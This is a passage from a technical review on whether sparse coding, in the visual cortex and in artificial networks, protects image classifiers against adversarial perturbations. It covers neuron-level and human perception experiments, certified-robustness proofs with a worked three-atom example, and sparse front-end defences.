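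If V1 uses such a code, robustness arguments based on L1 may not apply to it. Under L1, a unit's output rises gradually from zero as its input crosses the threshold, whereas the hard threshold associated with L0 makes the output jump. With a threshold of 0.3, raising the input from 0.299 to 0.301 raises the output from 0 to 0.001 under L1, but from 0 to 0.301 under the hard threshold.

### Competition between V1 neurons

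Sparse activity could arise from high thresholds alone, so it does not show that neurons compete. Chettih and Harvey (2019) tested for competition in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*. They used light to add about six spikes to a single excitatory neuron in an awake mouse viewing faint gratings, and recorded the neuron's neighbours. On average, the extra spikes suppressed other neurons, and suppressed similarly tuned neurons more than dissimilar ones. The population's response to the stimulated neuron's preferred stimulus fell by around 2 per cent.

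The LCA predicts this pattern, and the evidence is causal, which is rare in this area. But the match is incomplete. Neurons less than 70 micrometres apart tended to excite one another. Suppression depended on similarity in preferred orientation and temporal frequency but apparently not in spatial frequency (the fineness of the stripes), although spatial frequency should matter if inhibition follows the overlap between atoms. The effects were also tiny. Chettih and Harvey estimate that measuring one neuron's influence on another with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 would take about 2,500 repeats, and they had 150 to 200. They could establish a trend over more than 150,000 pairs, but nobody has checked the LCA's inhibitory weights pair by pair.

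A more serious complication appears when several neurons are active together. Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, stimulated groups of 1 to 100 neurons with the same preferred orientation while mice viewed a grey screen. They trained a decoder to read orientation from other nearby neurons. Stimulating one or two cells made the decoder less likely to output those cells' preferred orientation, in line with Chettih and Harvey, but stimulating 10 or more made it more likely. In the LCA, each additional active unit with a similar atom adds to the inhibition, so the effect does not reverse.

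Ogando and colleagues recorded about 1,400 cells per session, so groups of 10 to 100 are roughly 0.7 to 7 per cent of them. In Yoshida and Ohki's data, 2.5 per cent of cells respond to a natural image, which is well within that range. The comparison is limited, because a natural image activates cells with varied preferences and also provides visual input. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* also reports stimulating groups of neurons, and notes that most cortical synapses are weak, so activating one neuron may have quite different effects from activating ten. V1 contains circuitry for both competition and mutual support between similar neurons, and it isn't clear which dominates during ordinary vision.

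### Attacks on neurons in inferior temporal cortex

Researchers have tested adversarial sensitivity most directly in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition in primates. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 IT sites in a macaque. The connection weights in a monkey's brain are unknown, so they computed the perturbations using a model of it. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each site, they used the network to compute the perturbation that should change the site's response most. Then they showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, retrained the model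 on the responses, and repeated the process over six days.

To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided each neuron's or unit's change in response by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images. In a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, perturbations changed the responses of units just before the output by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

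That comparison probably overstates the brain's robustness. Guo and colleagues had full access to the artificial networks but only an approximate model of the monkey, so their figure for IT is a lower bound on its sensitivity. At the smallest perturbation size, the measured effect was still rising, having grown 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved.

IT neurons responded to perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, which people detected with 51 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a smaller change than turning one colour pixel from black to white, which has a norm of 1.73. A perturbation with a norm of about 4 on average (2.5 at one example site) was enough to make an image from a neuron's least preferred category drive it as strongly as images from its favourite category did. At a norm of 10, images from the least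 preferred category produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the favourite category.

These perturbed images did not usually look like members of the preferred category. Paiton and colleagues expected attacks on an LCA neuron to add recognisable parts of its preferred pattern, and no such parts were obvious here. This doesn't refute their account of a single sparse layer, because IT is several stages beyond V1. But IT gets most of its visual input via V1, so V1's code, however sparse, evidently lets these perturbations through, which limits how much such a layer could protect the brain.

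A perturbation that changes one neuron's response may not change what the animal sees. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception could seem robust despite sensitive neurons either because the population, or an area that reads from it, corrects the errors of individual neurons, or because perception is less robust than it appears. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) tests models of the human face, body and scene areas with perturbations of norm 5, which people could not detect, but describes the effect of such perturbations on actual brain responses as unknown.

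### Small perturbations and human judgement

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that adversarial perturbations can fool people too. They showed people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Perturbations computed from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect. But when perturbations of the same size were computed from an adversarially trained version, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category at an L2 norm of 30. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as those of the adversarially trained network.

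The older belief that people are robust to adversarial perturbations thus rested on a weak test. Showing people images made to fool a standard network is a transferred attack, which works poorly if the network's weaknesses differ from theirs. Attacks using a better substitute model found perturbations that earlier attacks had missed, just as adaptive attacks have broken defences that seemed secure.

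How relevant this is to adversarial robustness depends on how large a perturbation can be and still count as small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a norm of 30 changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness levels. Guo and colleagues point out that above a norm of about 20, pasting another object into the picture is enough to fool people. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a real image of the target category had no effect within their norm limit, so their perturbations are more efficient than blending. But if most people see a frog in an altered photograph of a dog, one can reasonably say that the picture now partly shows a frog. An adversarial example for a classifier is normally an image that people still label correctly, and that standard can't be applied to people themselves.

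*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using much smaller perturbations and a more sensitive task. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. They chose which version looked more like a cat, with no time limit. In other blocks they chose the one that looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the clearer or less distorted picture couldn't have produced the result.

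People favoured the version that the networks favoured, even when no pixel changed by more than 2 of the 255 levels, which for images of this size means an L2 norm of at most 3.5. The effect was reliable but small. At that size, people agreed with the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, where chance is 50, while a network not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3 per cent. People made few mistakes when asked only to classify the perturbed images, even at 16 levels. Human vision is sensitive to some of the signal that misleads networks, but far less so than the networks are.

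Biological wiring doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) attacked FlyNet, a model of the fly's visual system that follows its real synaptic connections. The adversarial textures worked like reverse-phi, a known motion illusion. The system computes motion from the correlation between neighbouring inputs, which both the textures and the illusion inverted. Altering this correlation alone made the model fail, so the weakness lay in the motion computation itself.

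### Is sparseness the cause?

Perturbations of a few brightness levels still fool human vision much less easily than they fool a standard classifier. Sparseness isn't necessary for this robustness, since the adversarially trained networks that matched IT in Guo and colleagues' comparison did no sparse inference. The brain could still rely on sparseness, but V1 also differs from standard networks in the smoothness of its population code, the spatial frequencies it prefers and how noisy its neurons are. There is separate evidence that each of these contributes to robustness.

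The argument from smoothness starts with principal components analysis of a population's responses to many images. The first component is the pattern of activity that varies most, the second is the one that varies most among those that remain, and so on. The variances of the components, in order, are called the eigenspectrum. In V1, the variance of the nth component falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^α. Later components tend to encode finer image details, so these details account for much of the variance if α is small. With 1,000 components, those after the hundredth hold 31 per cent of the variance when α is 1 and 70 per cent when α is 0.5. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, if α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause unboundedly large changes in the response.

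*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) found an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, as Stringer and colleagues had in mice. It used recordings from only 166 neurons, compared with about 10,000 in the mouse study. It also found that adversarially trained networks had higher exponents than standard ones, as the theory predicts, but still well below 1. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) describes a defence that draws on the 1/n spectrum and needs no adversarial examples for training.

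None of this is evidence about sparseness, because the eigenspectrum doesn't measure it. Rotating a population's responses, which replaces each neuron's activity with a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity, can make a sparse code dense without changing the variance of any principal component. Extreme sparseness can even make a code less smooth. If each neuron responded to only one image in a set, and each to a different one, the code would be as sparse as possible, but its eigenspectrum would be flat, with an α of 0.

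Kong and colleagues' second comparison concerned spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations often contain fine detail, so a system that does not respond to such detail will be unaffected by part of the attack. Many units in the standard networks responded most strongly to the finest stripes tested, whereas few cells in macaque V1 do. Adversarial training brought the networks closer to V1, raising the similarity score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for the smaller ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 increase is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so it is weak evidence by itself. The adversarially trained networks also predicted the responses of V1 neurons better. All three comparisons show that making a network robust makes it somewhat more like V1. They do not show whether making a network more like V1 in any one respect would make it robust.

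In *Simulating a primary visual cortex at the front of CNNs*, Dapello and colleagues (2020) built VOneNets by placing a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary image classifiers. The model has oriented filters with preferences drawn from recordings, simple- and complex-cell nonlinearities, and random noise that grows with a unit's response, as it does in real neurons. VOneNets resisted adversarial perturbations better than the original classifiers. But Teti points out in *LCANets* that this front end left out the sparsity and lateral competition observed in V1. Making a classifier more like V1 can therefore improve its robustness without adding sparsity or lateral competition.

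Noise seems to matter a good deal for robustness. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) calls it a surprisingly effective component of such models and finds that it helps networks for hearing as well as vision. Noise spreads out the responses to each input, so those to a clean input and its perturbed version overlap, and a classifier is more likely to treat them alike. The paper also measures a trade-off, because too much overlap between different classes lowers accuracy on clean inputs. V1 is noisy too, as the changing patterns of active cells in Yoshida and Ohki's mice show. Noise also makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, so a fair test has to average them over many runs.

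Another approach is to train a network to match neural data, in the hope that it picks up whatever makes the brain robust. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, penalised a classifier when its representations of two images were more or less similar than the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex to those images. The classifier became more resistant to noise and adversarial attacks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't identify the cause. Similarity is often measured by the angle between two patterns of activity, and rotating a sparse code into a dense one leaves that angle unchanged, so a network could learn the right similarities without becoming sparse. Some of the relevant processing may also happen outside the cortex. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) attributes robust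 perception partly to electrical connections between cells in the eye.

No experiment appears to have changed how sparse activity is in a brain and then measured its resistance to adversarial images. Ogando and colleagues came closest. Much of the suppression between similar neurons in V1 passes through inhibitory cells that contain the hormone somatostatin. Activating a group of these cells with the same preferred orientation suppressed ambiguous activity in the other neurons, which made that orientation easier to decode from them. This is causal evidence that competition helps decoding, but the stimuli were ordinary gratings. A direct test would combine this technique with Guo and colleagues' method of fitting a model to V1 neurons and using it to design perturbations. It would compare the effect of the perturbations with the inhibitory cells active and silenced. The experimenters would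 need a separate model for each condition, since perturbations designed for the normal circuit might fail on the altered one for reasons unrelated to robustness. They would also have to check that silencing the cells had not simply changed the noise or the overall strength of the responses.

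## When a small perturbation leaves a sparse code nearly unchanged

Sparse codes can also have certified robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) proved that if the inactive atoms are far enough from switching on, a small change to the image changes the sparse code only slightly, and a linear classifier applied to the code gives the same answer. Their theorem covers codes that exactly minimise the L1 objective E, and perturbations with a bounded L2 norm. It uses only measurements of the dictionary, the classifier and the image, with no assumption about how the images were generated.

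### The encoder gap

When a minimizes E, each atom's inner product with the residual r = x − Da has absolute value at most λ. An atom's slack is the gap between that absolute value and the limit, λ − |dᵢ · r|. Active atoms have zero slack, and an inactive atom with little slack is close to becoming active.

The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest slack among the dictionary's atoms. If it is positive, at most s atoms are active, and at least N − s atoms are inactive with a slack of τₛ or more. Mehta and Gray introduced the encoder gap in 2013 to study how classifiers built on sparse codes generalise to new data when there is no attacker.

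Whoever applies the theorem can choose s. In the three-atom example, where d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), λ = 0.1 and the image is (0.6, 0.8), the slacks are 0.04 for d₁, 0.02 for d₂ and 0 for d₃. With s = 1, both d₁ and d₂ have to stay inactive, so the gap τ₁ is the slack of d₂, 0.02. With s = 2, only d₁ has to stay inactive, so the gap τ₂ is the slack of d₁, 0.04. But d₂ and d₃, which overlap, may then be active together.

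### Measuring the overlap

The restricted isometry constant ηₛ describes how far any s atoms are from being orthogonal. It is the smallest number for which every code z with at most s non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − ηₛ) ‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + ηₛ) ‖z‖₂²

If ηₛ is close to 0, a sparse code and the image it produces have nearly the same length. If it is close to 1, some combination of s atoms may nearly cancel, so that a sizeable change in the code barely changes the image. In the example, η₁ is 0 because each atom has length one, and η₂ is 0.8, the overlap between d₂ and d₃. The three atoms together can cancel completely, since d₃ − 0.6d₁ − 0.8d₂ is zero, so η₃ is 1.

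Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable for a large dictionary, but the overlaps between atoms give an upper limit. The crudest limit is (s − 1)μ, where μ is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms. A tighter limit is the Babel function, the largest sum of overlaps between one atom and s − 1 others. In the example it is 0.8 for s = 2 and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for s = 3. A limit of 1 or more is useless because it doesn't guarantee that 1 − ηₛ is positive, as the theorem requires.

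### The stability lemma and the certificate

Let a be the code for x and a′ the code for x + δ, where δ has an L2 norm of at most ν. The stability lemma states that if τₛ > 2ν, then

‖a′ − a‖₂ ≤ ν / √(1 − ηₛ)

The proof begins by showing that the reconstruction cannot move further than the image. Each code minimises its own objective, so moving from it towards the other code cannot lower that objective. Combining the two conditions gives ‖D(a′ − a)‖₂² ≤ δ · D(a′ − a). The right-hand side is at most ν‖D(a′ − a)‖₂, so ‖D(a′ − a)‖₂ is at most ν.

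The perturbation and the movement of the reconstruction therefore each change the residual by at most ν. Since the atoms have length one, no atom's inner product with the residual changes by more than 2ν, so the N − s atoms with more than 2ν of slack stay inactive. Both codes then use only the other s atoms, so a′ − a has at most s non-zero entries and the restricted isometry constant applies to it. This gives (1 − ηₛ)‖a′ − a‖₂² ≤ ‖D(a′ − a)‖₂² ≤ ν², and taking square roots yields the lemma.

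The condition τₛ > 2ν is stricter than necessary, and τₛ > ν would be enough. The optimality conditions imply that the residual is the closest point to x among all vectors whose inner products with the atoms lie between −λ and λ. These vectors form a convex set, and projecting two images onto a convex set never moves them further apart. A perturbation of size at most ν therefore moves the residual by at most ν.

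To get from the code to the label, Sulam and colleagues use the classifier margin ρ, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They also need c, the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. A perturbation changes the difference between two scores by at most c‖a′ − a‖₂, which by the lemma is at most cν/√(1 − ηₛ). The label cannot change while this is smaller than ρ. The classifier's answer is therefore certain to survive any perturbation of L2 norm ν as long as

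ν ≤ min{ τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c }

The gap term, τₛ/2, ensures that the inactive atoms stay inactive. The margin term, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c, ensures that changes in the remaining coefficients do not alter the label. The certified radius for an image is the largest value over all choices of s. In practice one has to replace ηₛ with the Babel function, which can only make the radius smaller.

### A certified radius for the three-atom example

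Suppose a classifier has two classes, with weights (0, 0, 1) for class A and (0, 1, 0) for class B. The code (0, 0, 0.9) gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0, so the margin ρ is 0.9. The distance c between the weight vectors is √2.

| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder gap τₛ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Restricted isometry constant ηₛ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gap term | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Margin term | 0.64 | 0.28 |
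| Largest ν allowed | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The certified radius is 0.02, or 2 per cent of the length of the image. It is set by the gap term, which is smaller than the margin term. With s = 2, the margin term would be smaller only if the margin fell below about 0.063.

In this example, the nearest image at which the classifier stops preferring A is (0.3, 0.9), where the code is (0, 0.44, 0.44) and the two scores are equal. That image is 0.316 away from the original, about 16 times the certified radius. Most of the difference arises because the gap term limits the radius to perturbations that activate no extra atoms, whether or not those atoms would change the label. A perturbation of about 0.033 in the worst direction activates d₂, but making B win takes one nearly ten times as large.

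No atom has more slack than λ, so the gap term cannot exceed λ/2, which is 0.05 here. Raising λ to 0.2 doubles both the slacks and the certified radius, which becomes 0.04, while the coefficient of d₃ shrinks from 0.9 to 0.8. The radius peaks at about 0.12 when λ is about 0.61, then shrinks as the margin falls. The scores become equal at (0.3, 0.9) throughout, so a larger λ here makes more of the classifier's robustness provable without increasing it.

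### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Sulam and colleagues first checked the certificate on artificial data, built from a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of only 0.054. They labelled the data with a random linear classifier and discarded examples with margins below 0.05, so the classifier was right on every clean example. Projected gradient descent changed none of the classifier's predictions within the smallest certified radius. The certificate was somewhat loose, since accuracy held up beyond it.

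For the MNIST digits, they trained a dictionary of 256 atoms together with a linear classifier, penalising classification errors, large classifier weights and overlap between atoms. During training they approximated each code with 25 steps of a fast version of ISTA. For the certificates they used these iterations only to identify the active atoms, then solved for the coefficients exactly, because the encoder gap comes from the optimality conditions at the true minimum. The certificate therefore does not strictly cover the LCAs that Paiton and colleagues attacked, which stop after a fixed number of steps.

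They reported certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a given size. On 200 test images, their certificate gave results comparable to those of randomized smoothing, a popular method that works with any classifier. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. The larger that label's lead over the others, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the result. Noise with a larger variance allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy.

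The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation once the code is known, whereas smoothing has to estimate probabilities from many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong (0.01 per cent in this comparison). Smoothing also produces a different classifier at each noise level, while the sparse coding classifier needs no modification. But smoothing has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure. The comparison used only 200 digits, which is a small sample for judging the two methods.

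The MNIST models used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which cap the certified radius at 0.1 and 0.15. The larger λ allowed larger radii overall, but the simpler codes it produces can make the classifier less accurate. If λ exceeds every atom's inner product with the image, the code is zero, and the classifier assigns every such image to the same class.

The paper also bounds the difference between a classifier's average loss under attack on its training images and on new ones. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is the largest possible loss multiplied by √((P + 1)N/m), for P pixels, N atoms and m training images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 training images, the square root is about 1.8, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and has no practical use. The certificates do not depend on this bound, since each one comes from measurements on a single test image.

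### Guarantees that assume sparse data

The earlier guarantees in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) rest on the stronger assumption that each clean image is exactly a sparse combination of known atoms. The paper analyses when an algorithm can recover that combination from a perturbed image well enough to classify the image. It also covers models with several layers, in which each layer's code is itself a sparse combination of atoms from the next dictionary. It compares layered thresholding, which is the forward pass of an ordinary convolutional network, with layered basis pursuit, which minimises an L1 objective at every layer.

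Their theorems give stronger guarantees for basis pursuit than for thresholding mainly when the coefficients differ in size. For a single layer with a coherence of 0.054 and almost no noise, the thresholding theorem allows up to nine active atoms in a neighbourhood if their coefficients are equal, but only one if the smallest coefficient is a tenth of the largest. The basis pursuit theorem allows up to six in either case. Thresholding does worse with unequal coefficients because a weak atom's overlap with a strong one can outweigh the weak atom's own signal.

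These conditions are hard to meet. In the three-atom example, the coherence is 0.8, so the limit for basis pursuit is ⅓(1 + 1/0.8) = 0.75, and the theorem doesn't cover even a code with one active atom. The encoder gap still provides a certificate in this example. The error bound also grows with depth, because each layer multiplies it by 7.5 times the square root of the number of active atoms per patch. With four active atoms, the factor is 15 per layer and 3,375 over three layers. Romano and colleagues found that layered basis pursuit also resisted attacks better on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold on real data. The attack took only one gradient step, so it was a weak test.

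Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, kept the assumption that the clean data are sparse but proved a theorem that also allows atoms to form groups that switch on and off together, with a different penalty for each group. For the ordinary L1 penalty, the penalty weight need only be at least three times the size of the local noise, instead of four, and the error in any coefficient is at most six times the noise, instead of 7.5. They also showed how to rewrite a layered model as one large sparse coding problem. The solution differs a little from the layered one, but errors no longer build up from layer to layer.

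### Related guarantees without sparse inference

The idea of keeping inactive units inactive also works without competition between units. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extended it to networks of rectified units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. An inactive unit stays inactive if the perturbation is smaller than the size of the unit's negative input divided by the length of its weight vector. If this holds for a chosen set of inactive units, one can ignore them and measure the sensitivity of the smaller network that remains. Keeping fewer units inactive permits a larger perturbation but leaves a more sensitive network, the same trade-off as in choosing s.

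In a two-layer network trained on MNIST, at most half the neurons in each layer were active for any test image. Ignoring the inactive neurons typically reduced the estimated sensitivity of such networks by a factor of two or three, compared with a single estimate for all possible inputs. Muthukumar and Sulam thus show that ordinary feedforward networks have some of the protection that the encoder gap gives sparse codes.

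Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derived robustness certificates for classifiers that use sparse principal components analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of a few pixels, about 5 per cent of them in the MNIST experiments, so the weights are sparse rather than the code. If the classifier applied to these components is linear, the whole system is linear and its certificate is exact. For perturbations with a bounded L2 norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the combined weights that separate the two classes. For L-infinity perturbations, the margin is divided by the L1 norm of those weights instead.

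The same calculation can be applied to the three-atom example, using a linear layer that outputs the inner products 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and the same class weights as before. The margin is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, the combined weights are d₃ − d₂ = (0.6, −0.2), and the radius is 0.2/0.632 = 0.316. The sparse coding classifier changed its answer at exactly this distance, because the two classifiers share a boundary in that part of the image plane. Competition raised the margin from 0.2 to 0.9 without moving the boundary, and it made the classifier's robustness much harder to prove. Other class weights could give a different result, but this example shows that a larger margin in the code does not always mean that a larger change to the image is needed to change the answer.

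Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse weights increase the certified radius by shrinking the norms in its denominator. This is plausible for L-infinity perturbations, because a component of length one can have an L1 norm as high as 28 if it uses all 784 pixels, but only about 6.2 if it uses 39. The argument is weaker for L2 perturbations. Ordinary principal components have length one and are orthogonal, so together they never amplify a perturbation, and sparse components of the same length cannot improve on that worst case.

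Their experiments fit this difference, since sparse components helped most under L-infinity attacks. When a one-step attack could change each MNIST pixel by 0.1, accuracy fell below 80 per cent with ordinary components but stayed above 95 per cent with sparse ones. However, they used a nonlinear network on top of the components, so the exact certificates don't apply to these results, and they reported accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy.

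### When active atoms nearly cancel

The bound in the stability lemma grows without limit as ηₛ approaches 1, and some learned dictionaries have ηₛ close to 1. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, trained a dictionary of 784 atoms on 50,000 MNIST digits and calculated how far a tiny change in the image moves the code. They compared random noise, swaps that move the image towards another randomly chosen digit, and distortions that warp the digit slightly, with typical shifts of a quarter of a pixel.

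For perturbations of equal size, the code changed most under distortions, less under swaps and least under noise. Distortions had more effect than swaps at all five values of λ tested. A representation for recognising digits should respond less to distortions than to swaps, since a slight distortion leaves a 3 looking like a 3, while a swap usually turns it into something else. The hidden layer of an ordinary network trained on labelled digits responded in this way.

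The sensitivity comes from overlapping atoms that are active together. At the image (0.3, 0.9) in the running example, d₂ and d₃ are both active with coefficients of 0.44. Adding 0.1(d₃ − d₂), which is (0.06, −0.02), changes the image by 0.063. The code becomes (0, 0.34, 0.54), a change of 0.141, which is 2.24 times the change in the image. Luther and Seung show that a perturbation along the difference between two active atoms with overlap g grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − g). The overlap between d₂ and d₃ is 0.8, so the factor is 1/√0.2, or 2.24.

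The stability lemma contains the same factor. For s = 2, ηₛ is 0.8 and the bound is ν/√0.2, so this perturbation moves the code as far as the lemma permits. The objection is therefore consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee is useful for dictionaries with a small ηₛ, but Luther and Seung found a learned dictionary with a large one.

A combination of more than two atoms can cancel more completely than a pair. The first MNIST digit had 122 active atoms. The largest overlap between any two of them was about 0.6, so a perturbation along a pair would grow at most about 1.6 times, but a perturbation along one combination of all 122 grew 6.33 times. A pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to do the same. In the lemma, η₁₂₂ is therefore at least 0.975, so with s = 122 the margin term would be at most 16 per cent of its value for orthogonal atoms. This digit also far exceeds the coherence limit,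 since (s − 1)μ is at least 73 and should be below 1.

Distortions trigger this weakness because strongly overlapping atoms tend to look like shifted copies of each other. Across ten such pairs, the atoms mostly added brightness to an image or mostly removed it, while the differences between paired atoms moved brightness from one place to another with almost no net change, as a small shift of a pen stroke does.

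Low sensitivity to random noise does not imply low sensitivity to an attack. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all 784 directions in image space, and only 122 of them affected the code for this digit, so on average 84 per cent of the energy had no effect. An attacker can put all the energy into the direction that the code amplifies most. That direction looked like fine-grained noise here, so a perturbation could look random and still be close to the worst case for the code.

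A classifier can resist small perturbations even when the sparse code it reads is sensitive to them. Luther and Seung point out that Paiton and colleagues reported the robustness of the classifier's output, and that a classifier can learn to give little weight to unstable directions in the code. Luther and Seung's tests on clean digits suggest that learning this takes plenty of labelled data. With more than ten labels per class, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on raw pixels, though no better than on the output of a wide network with random weights. With fewer labels it did worse on sparse codes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example and cannot reweight the code's directions, did worse on sparse codes than on pixels however many labels it had.

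### Overcomplete dictionaries and larger images

The obvious remedy is to keep the atoms from overlapping, as the penalty did in the MNIST experiment of Sulam and colleagues. Their 256 atoms were in a 784-dimensional space, so in principle all of them could have been orthogonal. Orthogonal atoms would make ηₛ zero and the margin term as large as possible. The guarantee is therefore strongest when an ordinary layer could compute the exact sparse code in a single feedforward pass with a threshold, without competition between atoms.

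This conflicts with the geometric argument of Paiton and colleagues, in which protection comes from competition between overlapping atoms and should increase as the dictionary becomes more overcomplete. Both arguments may be sound, but evidence for one does not support the other. Luther and Seung expect a penalty on overlap to become less effective as the dictionary grows, and simple geometry supports this. With 768 atoms for 256 pixels, as in one of the networks that Paiton and colleagues studied, the Welch bound implies that the coherence is at least about 0.051. Even at that limit, (s − 1)μ stays below 1 only for codes with at most 20 active atoms.

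As of 2026, MNIST, with ten classes of 28 × 28 greyscale digits, appears to be the largest image problem with a published certified accuracy from any of the guarantees discussed here. Sulam and colleagues used CIFAR-10 only to show that learned dictionaries have positive encoder gaps on small photographs. Larger photographs would need convolutional dictionaries, which repeat each pattern at every position, so neighbouring copies of a smooth pattern overlap heavily. Sulam and colleagues warn that the conditions on coherence may become prohibitive in that setting, and suggest defining the encoder gap locally, patch by patch. Without such an extension, the case for the convolutional sparse coding layers in larger classifiers rests on how well they withstand attacks.

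## Sparse coding in front of and inside image classifiers

Engineers have added sparse coding to image classifiers in two ways. Some put it in a front end, which encodes the image sparsely and passes a cleaned version to an ordinary network. Others replace one of the network's layers with a sparse coding layer and train the whole system on labelled images. The evidence for both designs comes from attacks, mostly published between 2018 and 2023, and its strength depends on how much the attacker knew about the sparse code.

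### How a sparse front end removes a perturbation

Suppose every image is a combination of K patterns from an orthonormal basis of N patterns, where N is the number of pixels. The front end computes all N coefficients, keeps the K largest and rebuilds the image from them. A clean image passes through unchanged, while a perturbation spread evenly over all N patterns loses most of its energy. Marzi and colleagues analysed this defence for linear classifiers in 2018 and estimated that it reduces the effect of an attack to roughly K/N of its undefended size.

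A linear classifier with weights w gives an image x the score w · x. If each pixel can change by at most ε (an L-infinity limit), the perturbation that raises the score most is ε sign(w). It raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 784 pixels, with weights of absolute value 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.784.

Each pattern ψₖ contributes ε(ψₖ · w)(ψₖ · sign(w)) to the rise. Over all N patterns these contributions add up to ε‖w‖₁, so the average contribution is 1/N of the total. If the attack does not change which K patterns the front end keeps, and those patterns have no special relation to w, the front end lets through K/N of the rise on average. With N = 784 and K = 24, about 3 per cent of N, this reduces the rise from 0.784 to an average of 0.024.

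That calculation assumes an attacker who ignores the front end. An attacker who knows about it will use only w_K, the part of w that lies along the kept patterns, and add ε sign(w_K), which raises the score by ε‖w_K‖₁. If each pattern covers a single pixel, this is K/N of the original effect. If the patterns spread across the whole image, it can be as much as √(K/N) on average. In the example that is 17 per cent, or 0.137, so the front end reduces the effect by a factor of about 6 instead of 33.

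The assumptions also favour the defence. An attacker may be able to push a weak coefficient into the top K. A trained classifier is likely to give more weight to patterns that images use, so the kept patterns may carry more than an average share of the attack. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to neural networks by treating them as approximately linear around each image. They concluded that sparsity is a crucial tool against attacks, but acknowledged that they had used only simple datasets and small networks.

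### The encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues

In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues built a front end for colour photographs based on several features of the visual system, including an overcomplete dictionary and noisy units. They trained every part on clean images and tested it mainly on CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours.

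The encoder cuts each image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so each patch is a list of 48 numbers. It takes the inner product of each patch with each of 500 atoms, so the dictionary is about ten times overcomplete. Bakiskan and colleagues learned these atoms with an L1 sparse coding objective like E, but the encoder does not minimise that objective for a new image. There is therefore no explaining away between atoms, and the arguments from curved response surfaces and from the encoder gap do not apply.

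For each patch, the encoder keeps the 50 inner products with the largest absolute values. It then randomly discards each of these with probability 0.95, during use as well as training, leaving 2.5 on average. If an attacker forces a new atom into the top 50, it therefore has a 5% chance of being kept on any one run.

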